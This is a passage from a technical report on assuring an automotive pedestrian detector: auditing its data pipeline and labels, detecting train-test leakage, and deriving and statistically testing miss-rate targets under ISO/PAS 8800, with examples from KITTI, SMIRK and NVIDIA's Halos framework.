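If a certified chip gives the child a score of 0.30, that score results from what the network learned, much of it from its data. An assessor of the data pipeline can examine the team's records and have someone recheck samples of the data.

A good way to start is to pick one test image at random and ask for its history. This includes which car recorded it, when that car's camera was last calibrated, who drew the bounding boxes, who checked them, why the image went into the test set, and which versions of the detector the team has already tried on it.

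### From specification to release

Most failures in the pipeline leave a trace, provided that the team keeps the right record.

| Step | Possible failure | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Data specification | Nobody asks for children at dusk | Links from each safety requirement to a data requirement |
| Collection plan | Drivers record mostly dry weekday mornings | Drive log with route, time and weather |
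| Sensor calibration | A camera shifts in its mount | Calibration report for each car and date |
| Labelling | Annotators skip half-hidden pedestrians | Labelling guide; annotator's ID on every box |
| Quality control | Reviewers check existing boxes but never look for missing ones | Results of blind re-labelling |
| Selection | A filter discards dark images as poor quality | List of rejected images, with reasons |
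| Split into training and test sets | Frames from one drive end up in both sets | Drive, place and date of every image |
| Versioning | Nobody knows which labels trained the detector | Checksum of each dataset version, linked to the weights |
| Release | The team forgets a known gap | Signed release note listing unmet requirements |

Even a small calibration error can put labels in the wrong place. Labelling teams often use lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, to help place boxes around objects in camera images. If the camera has turned by one degree since its last calibration, the box for a child 20 metres away will be about 35 centimetres to the side, roughly the child's width.

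The labelling guide also needs to be detailed. The original AMLAS guide, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), gives a sample rule that annotators record a pedestrian's position at the point of the body closest to the roadway. Without such a rule, one annotator might mark the visible half of a child behind a car while another guesses where the rest of her is. The AMLAS guide also cites a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after the team replaced a majority vote of three eye specialists with labels that the same three settled by adjudication.

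An assessor may find that many of these records don't exist. For their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve industry professionals and researchers. In this small sample, some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for conforming to it. The thesis also explains that starting late can cause long delays, because a team that discovers a gap in its data may have to record new scenes, retrain the network and verify it again, which takes much longer than rewriting code.

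### The dataset lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800 arranges the data work in a six-phase, V-shaped lifecycle. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes this lifecycle from the viewpoint of the chipmaker Qualcomm. The team derives dataset requirements from the detector's safety requirements and from its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, light, speeds and traffic in which the system is designed to work. It then designs the dataset, for example by deciding how much footage to record and how much to simulate, and implements the design by collecting and labelling the data. Verification checks the finished dataset against the written requirements, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Maintenance continues after release because streets change and new kinds of road user appear, such as electric scooter riders.

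Alongside these phases, the team analyzes the safety of the dataset. One method, the hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. Engineers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the requirements and ask what each would mean. With "no", they might find that the dataset has no pedestrians at night, and with "wrong", that children are labeled as adults. The method can miss problems that none of the engineers think of.

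Verification is the easiest phase to audit, but examples from Abbaspour and colleagues show that a pass can mean little. One requirement calls for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated rightly fails, but 10,000 annotated images of an empty motorway would pass. The check would also count an image as annotated if the annotator had boxed three pedestrians and overlooked a fourth.

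Another of their requirements excludes any sample in which more than 70% of the pedestrian is hidden. A limit is sensible because annotators struggle to label a person who is almost invisible. But the child between the parked cars may be 80% hidden when the detector could first detect her. If the test set leaves out such children, the results won't include the detector's failures on them. An assessor should therefore ask what else protects people who are more than 70% hidden, such as a lower speed next to parked cars.

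### Four properties and how to check them

Hawkins and colleagues sort data requirements by four properties: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The table gives a requirement for the pedestrian detector under each property, with invented thresholds.

| Property | Meaning | Example requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the vehicle and its roads | Every image comes from the production camera, 1.2 to 1.5 metres above the road, in a country where the car will be on sale | Compare image records with the vehicle specification |
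| Completeness | The data cover the listed conditions | At least 500 different pedestrians for each combination of light, weather, visibility and body size | Count them |
| Accuracy | The labels match the scene | At most 1 unlabelled pedestrian in 1,000 | Re-label a random sample |
| Balance | No important group is too rare | Children make up at least 20% of pedestrians, both by day and after dusk | Count by group |

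The number of examples needed for completeness grows quickly. Four kinds of light, three of weather, three degrees of visibility and two body sizes make 72 combinations, so at 500 pedestrians per combination the team needs 36,000. These must be different pedestrians, because a camera that films one child for two seconds at 30 frames per second produces 60 images of the same child. Hawkins and colleagues admit that full completeness is impossible for most practical systems and want the team to list the gaps and justify them. Whether the team has listed the right conditions is a separate question about the test set.

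A team can easily check balance for the wrong feature. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from men. The vehicle's detector could have a dataset with equal numbers of children and adults but hardly any children after dark. A balanced test set also contains rare situations more often than they occur on the road, so the team has to weight the results, as in O'Brien's formula, before it quotes an overall miss rate.

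ISO/PAS 8800 has a longer list of nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. The most important addition for an assessor is independence, which means no information leaks between the training and test data. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, which *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists, covers data quality for machine learning in any industry and can help with the measurements.

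### How many pedestrians have no label?

The best public figures on labelling errors come from researchers who relabelled well-known driving datasets. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used German dataset. These images originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Annotators marked every human they could find, using two different procedures. At least eleven people then answered simple questions about each box, such as whether it contained a real human and what the person was doing. The share of positive answers gave the probability that the box contained a pedestrian. In a check of 200 images, the new labels still missed about 0.5% of pedestrians.

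The study's main result is that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. This figure is based on the 206 errors that remained after strict filtering, which kept only pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall, with a probability above 80%, and outside the areas marked in KITTI as incompletely labelled. Of these pedestrians, 97 had no box and 109 had a badly placed one. The number of missing pedestrians ranges from 42 with stricter filters to 683 with looser ones.

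The right filter for label errors depends on the driving function. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a child 1.2 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 22 metres. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes hard on a dry road stops in about 19 metres. For emergency braking at that speed, errors on pedestrians at least 40 pixels tall therefore matter most. KITTI had 42 unlabelled pedestrians of that size, or 91 including less certain cases.

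In a larger project, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-labelled four datasets, including all of KITTI's training images and the validation images of Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. Experts reviewed samples and estimated that the original labels missed 41.5% of objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The KITTI figure is high partly because it includes areas where the labels were never claimed to be complete. The table uses the strict filter of 40 pixels and 80% probability to make the two studies roughly comparable.

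| Objects | Missing, per 100 original labels | Badly placed, per 100 original labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, pedestrians only | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| KITTI, seven classes | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Cityscapes, eight classes | 3.6 | 2.1 |

In KITTI, labels for pedestrians have about twice the error rate of labels for all classes together, which is a problem for a pedestrian detector. The experts estimated that even the new labels missed 11.6% of objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes. Both are older research datasets, and carmakers rarely publish error rates for their own labels, so commercial data may be better or worse.

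### What missing labels do to the measured miss rate

Suppose a test set shows 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 have no label. The detector misses 10 of the 9,900 labelled ones, so the team reports a miss rate of 0.1%. If the detector also misses all 100 unlabelled pedestrians, it has missed 110 of 10,000, or 1.1%. If it finds all of them, the true rate is 0.1%, and the test wrongly counts 100 correct detections as false alarms. In general,

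true miss rate = (1 − u) · m + u · q

where u is the share of pedestrians without a label, m is the miss rate on labelled pedestrians, and q is the miss rate on unlabelled ones. A 1% labelling gap can thus hide a miss rate eleven times the reported one.

There is reason to expect a high q, because annotators tend to overlook people who are small or half hidden, and those people are hard for a detector to find too. The detector may also have learned to miss them, because training treats an unlabelled child as background. The 2026 project by Penquitt and colleagues offers some evidence for this. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 74.7 out of 100 against those labels and only 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that takes class names as text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The comparison covers all classes and includes the areas that KITTI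 left incompletely labelled, so the effect on an ordinary test set would be smaller. On Cityscapes, however, all six detectors scored somewhat higher against the new labels.

The ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same in that project, so a flawed test set can be good enough for choosing between two models, which is what researchers mostly use it for. But certification requires the absolute miss rate, which the missing labels distort.

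To find missing labels without relabelling everything, teams usually run a detector and have people check every box that has no matching label. In the 2025 study by Penquitt and colleagues, such methods overlooked up to 66% of the errors. On all four datasets in the 2026 project, sorting the unmatched boxes by the detector's confidence worked better than three specialised tools that rank suspicious labels, but it still found only 44% of the errors on Cityscapes. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports better results, including on real errors, from a tool trained on artificial ones.

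None of these methods can propose a box where the detector finds nothing, and this weakness matters more for certification than their average score. If the team searches the test set for unlabelled pedestrians with the detector under assessment, it will find only those the detector already detects. The pedestrians it misses, who would raise the measured miss rate, stay unlabelled. Using a different detector helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

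An assessor should therefore require people to label a random sample from scratch, without seeing the old labels or the detector's output. The most careful procedure in the 2025 study took about 104 seconds to draw each box and 125 to check it. At that speed, 10,000 boxes take about 635 hours, which is feasible for a carmaker's test set. The sample also has to be random so that label errors are checked in both directions. If the team re-checks only the 10 misses and finds that 4 were posters of people, the miss rate drops to 0.06%, but nobody has looked for errors in the detector's favour.

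### Labels from other models

Automatic labelling is attractive because it costs far less than human labelling. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), large pretrained models labelled the training images of four datasets in 1.27 hours for $1.18. The paper estimates that human labelling of the same images would take 6,703 hours and cost about $124,000. Its figures for accuracy per dollar imply that detectors trained on the automatic labels reached an average score of about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for human labels.

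Labelling training data with a model can be a reasonable trade-off, since a good test will reveal whether the detector learned too little. The risk is greater for test data, because if the labelling model and the detector both miss half-hidden children, the detector will still pass. Models trained on similar public images may well miss the same things.

A model's estimates are sometimes more accurate than human labels. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to estimate vehicle dimensions. In a small number of cases where the model's estimates and the human labels disagreed strongly, the human labels were wrong. But on the Waymo Open Dataset, the model's widths and heights were nearly always smaller than the labels. Random errors would go in both directions, so the difference looks systematic,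 perhaps because the two sets of measurements include different parts of the vehicle.

Many companies have people review automatic labels. These reviewers are not independent, because the suggested label influences them. In a 2026 project, Penquitt and colleagues compared answers given with and without a suggested class. Suggesting a class made people about 6 percentage points more likely to choose it on Cityscapes and 17 points more likely for kitchen objects in another dataset, but had no such effect on KITTI. If a quality-control record shows 99% agreement between reviewers and the labelling model, some of that agreement may reflect the reviewers' tendency to accept suggestions.

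### Leakage between training and test data

A test is meant to show how the detector handles scenes it was not trained on. Leakage, in which information about the test scenes reaches the training, undermines this. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes several forms. The crudest comes from shuffling individual video frames before splitting them, so that one frame of the child goes into training and a nearly identical one, a thirtieth of a second later, goes into the test. Another comes from recording both sets in the same streets. The Cityscapes dataset avoids both by assigning each city to only one set.

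Testing a model on streets it was trained on can greatly inflate its scores. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that the original training and test sets of nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, overlap greatly by location, and proposed splits that keep the areas apart. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) examined end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. Models trained on the usual split predicted stretches of road that no camera could see. Two of them used only the current frame, so they must have learned the road from training drives through the same place rather than remembered it from a moment earlier. When training and testing used separate areas, the overlap between predicted and true walkways fell by more than half, and the overlap for lane centrelines fell to about a third.

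Pedestrians move, so a pedestrian detector gains less from training on images of a particular street than a mapping model does. But if it has learned what a row of parked cars and lamp posts looks like without people, it may pick out a new shape there more easily. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) measured the effect of leakage on object detectors by adding leaked images. Leakage of 10 to 20% improved scores markedly on a clean split, but further leakage never raised them by more than 5% on a split that already leaked.

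An assessor can use that difference to test a split by adding some leakage and checking whether the score jumps. If it barely moves, the split was probably leaking already, as happened with a KITTI split. The test is not conclusive, because a detector that scores close to the maximum has little room to improve on any split. Comparing the locations of training and test images is simpler. If every image has coordinates and a drive number, a short script can list all test images within, say, 60 metres of a training image.

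Leakage can also happen through the developers. If they try fifty versions of the detector on one test set and keep the best, they have adapted it to that set, even if they never trained it on the test images. Certifiers can check for this by asking for a log of every run on the test data. Hawkins and colleagues also require a separate set of verification data that stays hidden from the developers. The people who collect it should look for realistic ways to make the detector fail.

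### Synthetic data

Some gaps in real data are unavoidable. For example, no responsible team will film a child running in front of a fast car, and Hawkins and colleagues use a very similar example. A simulator can fill these gaps. It also avoids the problem of missing labels, because it placed every pedestrian in the scene and can label each one exactly, including any part hidden behind a parked car.

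Synthetic data is weakest on relevance. A network may react differently to rendered skin, cloth or motion blur than to the real thing, even when the labels are perfect. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the team to identify the differences between simulation and reality and show that they do not matter for safety. One way is to rebuild a set of real scenes in the simulator and check whether the detector misses the same pedestrians in both. The team also has to record the simulator's settings so that an assessor can regenerate the images.

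In their worked example, Abbaspour and colleagues add simulated scenes with hazardous shadows to the test data and treat the result as objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements. They claim too much unless someone has shown that the simulated shadows affect the detector as real ones do. If a team instead alters real images, for example by darkening a daytime photograph to imitate dusk, it has to keep the original and the copy in the same set to avoid another source of leakage.

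### Qualifying the labelling tools

ISO/PAS 8800 devotes a clause to confidence in the tools used to develop an AI system, because these tools, like compilers, can introduce or hide errors.

Suppose the program that exports the labels drops every box less than 30 pixels high. The annotators see the correct boxes on their screens, but the small ones are missing from both the training and test sets, so comparing the training and test results would not reveal the error. The team can test such a program by drawing a few hundred boxes with known coordinates, including very small ones and some at the edge of the image, and checking that all of them come out unchanged. The team should repeat the check after every update.

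Teams should test the viewing software in a similar way. If it shrinks a large camera image to fit the annotator's screen, a distant pedestrian may become too small to see. A team can mix images with known pedestrians into the annotators' ordinary work and count how many of those pedestrians they find, which tests the software and the annotators together.

An automatic labeller is harder to qualify because it is a neural network. The team has to measure its error rate on images carefully labelled by people, separately for children, darkness and rain, which is the same kind of evidence the detector needs. A company that replaces its annotators with a model therefore has to deal with some of the problems of certifying a model, the hardest layer to certify, in its data pipeline as well.

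### Enough data, or data as planned?

In their safety argument, Hawkins and colleagues separate the claim that the datasets meet the written data requirements from the claim that meeting those requirements is sufficient to train a safe enough model. Their guide states that data alone cannot guarantee the model's safety.

An auditor can settle the first claim with counts, logs and re-labelled samples, but the second, that the data are sufficient, is harder to check. If the plan asked for 500 children at dusk and the team recorded 500, the auditor knows that the team followed the plan but has no established theory for calculating whether 500 is enough. The team can train the detector on 125, 250 and 500 of these recordings and see whether the miss rate is still falling, which is useful evidence but comes from running the model. This is a reason to rank the data pipeline between compute and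 the model in difficulty. It is harder to certify than compute because nobody can calculate how much data is enough, and easier than the model because much of the work consists of checks with clear answers.

Ricardo Camacho of Parasoft, a maker of software-testing tools, writes in All About Industries (2025) that an AI system's dataset is part of its specification. The National Academies' report makes a similar point about training examples. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that under ISO/PAS 8800, safety work shifts its focus from the implementation to the data and tools. If the data define what a pedestrian is, then an auditor who checks the data is checking a specification, with no higher document to compare it against. The auditor can confirm that every label follows the labelling guide, but this does not show that the guide and the images describe the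 right task.

This argument is stronger for test data than for training data. The detector still has a requirement stated in words, such as a maximum miss rate on city streets, and the team can test against it regardless of how the detector was trained. If the training set lacks images of children between parked cars, testing on a good test set will reveal the resulting errors, and the team can collect more images. No comparable check catches errors in the test set before the car is sold. Judging the test set is therefore about as hard as judging the model, because the measured miss rate can be no more trustworthy than the images and labels used to measure it.

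## What would show that the model meets its performance target?

A team can measure how often the detector misses pedestrians by testing it on correctly labelled images. The performance target sets the maximum acceptable miss rate and how confident the team must be, from the test results, that the model's miss rate is below this maximum.

### From a hazard to a miss rate

The derivation starts with a hazard, such as the car killing a pedestrian because the detector missed her. The team then decides how often this may happen per hour of driving. Most developers start from the death rate of human drivers, who, according to Topan and colleagues, cause one death in roughly 1 to 10 million hours, depending on the region. Developers often demand a rate ten times lower, partly because the human average includes impaired drivers. Suppose the team accepts one death in 10 million hours for the whole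 vehicle and allots a tenth of that, one in 100 million hours, to missed pedestrians.

Test results come as misses per pedestrian, so the team has to convert the hourly rate. Let an encounter be any occasion on which the car would hit a pedestrian unless it braked. Then

p = R / (E · h)

where p is the tolerable miss rate per encounter, R the tolerable number of deaths per hour, E the number of encounters per hour, and h the share of missed encounters that end in a death. With invented numbers, a city car has one encounter every 100 hours. When the camera misses the pedestrian, a radar triggers the brakes in nine cases out of ten, and one in ten of the remaining collisions is fatal, so h is 1 in 100. The result is 0.00000001 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0001, or one miss in 10,000 encounters.

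Each of these estimates needs a justification, because the limit depends on them. If the car often drives past schools and has an encounter every 10 hours, the limit tightens to 1 in 100,000. If instead an attentive driver brakes in 99 of every 100 cases that the car would otherwise get wrong, the limit relaxes to 1 in 100. The same detector could therefore be good enough for driver assistance and far too poor for a driverless taxi.

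Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, derive such limits more formally. They combine a hazard and operability study with a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of component failures lead to the hazard. At the bottom of the tree, they state the model's requirement as the probability of misclassifying an input drawn at random according to how often inputs occur in actual use. They consider their method the most practical for now and doubt that any general answer exists yet.

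The team also needs a limit on false alarms, because a detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would never miss one. A false alarm can make the car brake hard when nobody is there, which is known as ghost braking. This can cause a rear-end collision that the driver can do little to prevent.

### Misses per image, per encounter and per hour

Most published detector scores are calculated per image, but the camera takes many images of each child, and detectors with the same score can differ greatly in how often they miss a child entirely. Suppose the car still brakes in time if the detector finds a child in at least one of five consecutive images, and that the detector misses children in 5% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a child in all five images would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But the detector might find most children in every image and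 never find the 5% whose coats blend into the background. It would then miss the child in 1 encounter in 20.

Misses cluster in practice because consecutive images show the same person in the same light. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence of this in its safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The system's detector missed the pedestrian in 0.13% of the verification images that showed one within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, about 2 in every 100,000 sequences of five consecutive images would contain two or more misses. The actual figure was about 130 in 100,000, roughly 75 times as many.

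For this reason, a test set of 200,000 images does not provide 200,000 independent tests. Borg and colleagues verified their detector on 208,884 images, which came from about 1,850 simulated scenes with pedestrians and a few dozen with simple shapes. The number of scenes is a much better measure of the evidence for the detector's performance, but even that number overstates it, because only three different human figures appear in the scenes.

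A detector's misses per hour equal its miss rate per encounter multiplied by the number of encounters per hour. The same detector therefore has a low hourly rate on a motorway and a high one outside a school, so a developer who quotes an hourly rate has to say where the car drove.

### How many encounters without a miss?

If the true miss rate is p, the chance that the detector gets through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with confidence C that the miss rate is below p, the team has to make that chance no larger than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

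n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, n is 29,956. When p is small, n is approximately 3/p, here 30,000, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. The 95% confidence means that a detector that misses 1 in 10,000 or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that this detector has a 95% probability of being safe.

At one encounter every 100 hours, collecting 30,000 encounters would take 3 million hours of driving. Teams therefore test on recordings, on tracks with dummies and in simulators, and have to argue that the mixture resembles real traffic.

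The same reasoning works for hours of driving. For a target of one failure in 20,000 hours, the team needs about 60,000 hours without a failure. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 95,000 hours in total, because it now has to rule out that a worse system would have failed at most once.

| Target | Hours needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
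| 1 in 20,000 hours | 60,000 | 95,000 | 126,000 |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 474 million | 630 million |

These figures assume that the system stays the same throughout. If the team retrains the network after a failure, the count of hours restarts at zero unless the team has an argument that the old hours still apply to the new model.

A system that only just meets its target will almost certainly fail the test. One that averages 40,000 hours between failures, twice the 20,000-hour target, has only a 22% chance of completing 60,000 hours without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, a system would have to run about 28 times as long between failures as the target requires. A developer who expects to only just meet the target should plan a longer test that allows several failures, and should fix its length in advance to avoid the temptation to keep driving until the results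 look good.

### What RAND calculated in 2016

No test fleet could drive the 300 million hours in the last row of the table. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years.

The best-known version of this argument is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. It works in miles and uses the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade article, reports that under the study's method a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this, which is again 3/p. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that distance takes 11 million hours, or more than twelve years for 100 cars that never stop.

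RAND's total is about 27 times smaller than 300 million hours mainly because the targets differ. RAND asked only that the cars match human drivers, whose rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in about 3.7 million hours at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars are better takes more driving, because the data then have to separate two similar rates. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives 5 billion miles as both RAND's estimate for a 20% improvement and Volvo's for a 50% improvement. The paper objects that these estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. The simplest formula based on it wrongly gives no uncertainty after zero crashes.

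Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. The derivation above partly avoids this problem. A team that needs one death in 100 million hours can test the detector on 30,000 encounters and support the other factors with separate evidence, such as traffic records for the number of encounters and radar tests for the backup. This takes far less driving, but the result is a product of several estimates, so an error in any of them changes the result by the same proportion. If the radar catches five in ten of the pedestrians the detector misses, instead of nine in ten, the death rate is five times higher with the same detector.

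### The targets in NVIDIA's Halos framework

In NVIDIA's 2026 Halos brief, Topan and colleagues list four example safety requirements. The last column of the table adds the driving time each would require at 95% confidence.

| Requirement | Kind of vehicle | Target | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking works when the car turns across oncoming traffic | Driver assistance | Pass every variation of a standard consumer crash-avoidance test, with extra random changes | None, since the tests are fixed |
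| No ghost braking at high speed | Driver assistance | 1 failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| No collisions that may cause serious injury at unprotected intersections | Advanced driver assistance | 1 conflict that people could not generally control in 20,000 hours | 60,000 |
| No camera errors that matter for a lane change | Driverless | 1 failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |

NVIDIA wrote this framework and sells tools for carrying it out. The brief calls the numbers illustrative and contains no test results, so they show how a large developer thinks about targets but are not evidence of how well its cars perform.

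The numbers are also much less demanding than one death in 10 to 100 million hours. The intersection target allows serious conflicts 500 to 5,000 times as often as that, so the safety case needs an explanation of why hardly any of them would end in a death. Part of the explanation is that a driver is supposed to be watching, so a driverless car would need a different one.

For the intersection target, Topan and colleagues suggest extracting the intersections and testing only those instead of simulating all 60,000 hours, which can reduce the computation by orders of magnitude. The recordings still have to match where customers drive, because a dataset with too much motorway driving contains too few intersections for the hours it is meant to represent. Topan and colleagues also warn against looking only at the total. Their example, taken from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, is a car that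 is safer than human drivers overall but causes most of its accidents with pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

### A worked example with stop signs

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no pass marks. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, uses a road sign detector as an example of how a team might set its own.

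The derivation begins with the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles, for which Hawkins gives no value. Dividing this by the number of stop signs on those miles gives the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera photographs each sign many times, so the system architect decides in how many frames the detector has to find it, and the braking distance determines how early. The detector therefore has to find stop signs on the car's path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames within 80 metres. It also has to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position, and apparently may report a sign that isn't there in at most 1% of frames. At 10 frames per second, 1% is one false sign every ten seconds, so the tracking software has to filter out nearly all of them.

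Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a single number that engineers can compute on a test set. The detector finds more signs with a lower threshold on its confidence score (higher recall), but usually a larger share of the boxes it reports are wrong (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve over all thresholds, and mean average precision is its average across object classes.

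This step loses much of the information in the original requirements. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the stop signs in the test images, never reports a false one, and cannot find the other 10% at any confidence threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, although the original requirement was to find 95%. Hawkins does say the team has to justify the threshold against all three requirements. It would be simpler to report recall, false detections and position error separately, at the confidence threshold the car will use.

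In the example, people outside the development team built the verification set and added difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The chosen model kept its score above 0.90 up to a level of 0.5 for artificial haze, which stands in for fog. This result helps set operating limits, and Hawkins mentions that the team may have to restrict the car to a certain level of fog. The result does not give the number of stop signs missed per 1,000 miles, the quantity the derivation started with.

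### What SMIRK's tests found

SMIRK, the simulated braking system, is closer to the pedestrian detector in this report, and its code, data and safety case are public. The team followed AMLAS and deliberately limited the operational design domain to a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and speeds up to 70 km/h. A radar finds objects that the car would reach within four seconds. The pedestrian detector then checks whether the object is a pedestrian, and a separate network rejects images unlike the training data. The car brakes fully if the detector finds a pedestrian and the second network accepts the image.

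Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the model ran the verification tests.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as first written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

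Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The specification requires 99% of five-image runs to have no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail. The complete component fails 2.3% of runs, which exceeds that limit but is within the 3% limit used in the results. An assessor would have to find out which limit is correct before accepting the claim.

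The first row is also hard to interpret because its denominator includes images without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96%. Borg and colleagues report that their team took a long time to agree on what such measures mean. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. If the detector draws too small a box around a distant child, the test records a false positive, although braking would be the right response.

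The anomaly check, which the team added to prevent ghost braking, accounts for most of the misses. It raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The verification images contain a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, and almost all of the additional misses were of the worker. With the check in place, the system missed him in 3.8% of his images, compared with 0.13% for the woman. Within 80 metres, he accounts for nearly nine tenths of all misses. The result is still well inside the 7% limit, which shows that an overall limit can hide poor performance on one figure. If the specification had set a limit for each figure, say 1%, the system would have failed it on the worker.

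The team also tested the whole system, in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with objects such as cones. The distances, speeds, angles and pedestrian figures they listed allow 2,430 combinations, and the 25 scenarios cover every pair of values at least once. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit her. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. The detector made no mistake in either case, and a better one would not have helped, because the car did not have enough room to stop.

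By the formula above, 25 encounters without a missed pedestrian show only that the miss rate is below about 11%. Even that figure depends on drawing the scenarios at random from real traffic, which the team did not do. Scenario tests are good at revealing faults in how the parts work together, but there are far too few of them to establish a miss rate.

SMIRK's limits also weren't derived from a tolerable number of deaths. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guide, and the limits on misses and false positives draw on earlier research. The hazard analysis rated a missed pedestrian as easily controllable because the driver can still brake. That may well justify a loose limit, but nobody calculated how loose. The safety case shows that a small team can write down requirements, test them independently and publish everything, including the results that don't quite fit. It is weak evidence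 about a real car because SMIRK has only braked in simulation.

### Grading the tests instead of the results

All these targets limit what the model may get wrong. Two specialists at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, propose a different approach in *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), because ISO/PAS 8800 does not explain how a learned model can reach a particular ASIL. They add three phases to development (preparing the data, training the model and deploying it) and define properties that the result of each phase should have, such as robustness or interpretability. The development team then tests for these properties, and the more effective its test methods are, the higher the model's ASIL. The idea comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which assigns each test method a value for rigour.

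ISO 26262 already grades conventional software by the strictness of the methods used to develop it. The same approach can reasonably extend to the parts of a model's behaviour that no test can measure, such as failures that occur once in 100 million hours.

A team can measure how often a detector misses pedestrians, at least down to rates of around 1 in 10,000. Two detectors could go through the same demanding tests and earn the same ASIL even though one misses ten times as many children as the other. The proposal, as published, gives no failure rates that would distinguish them. Meeting an outcome-based target does establish a failure rate, but only for the traffic in the test set, so a sloppy team can reach the required number on a test set that leaves out the difficult cases.

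An assessor could reasonably ask for both, and Volkswagen's experience gives some support for this. According to CARIAD, one developer at Volkswagen found that the method helped his team identify gaps in its data. Another said that it let them define performance measures for particular scenarios as criteria for release, and this second use depends on measured outcomes.

### How well do detector scores predict driving?

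All of this assumes that a better detector makes a safer car. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, point out that average precision ignores how far away a road user is, which way they are facing, and what else is happening in the scene. Missing a pedestrian on a distant pavement therefore lowers the score as much as missing one directly in front of the car.

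*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car, changing only the detector. With each one, the car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres through dense traffic. Detectors with higher average precision had fewer collisions, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation to almost 0.96. Surprisingly, measures of how much the detector's errors changed the planned path correlated less strongly with collisions, at 0.77 or less.

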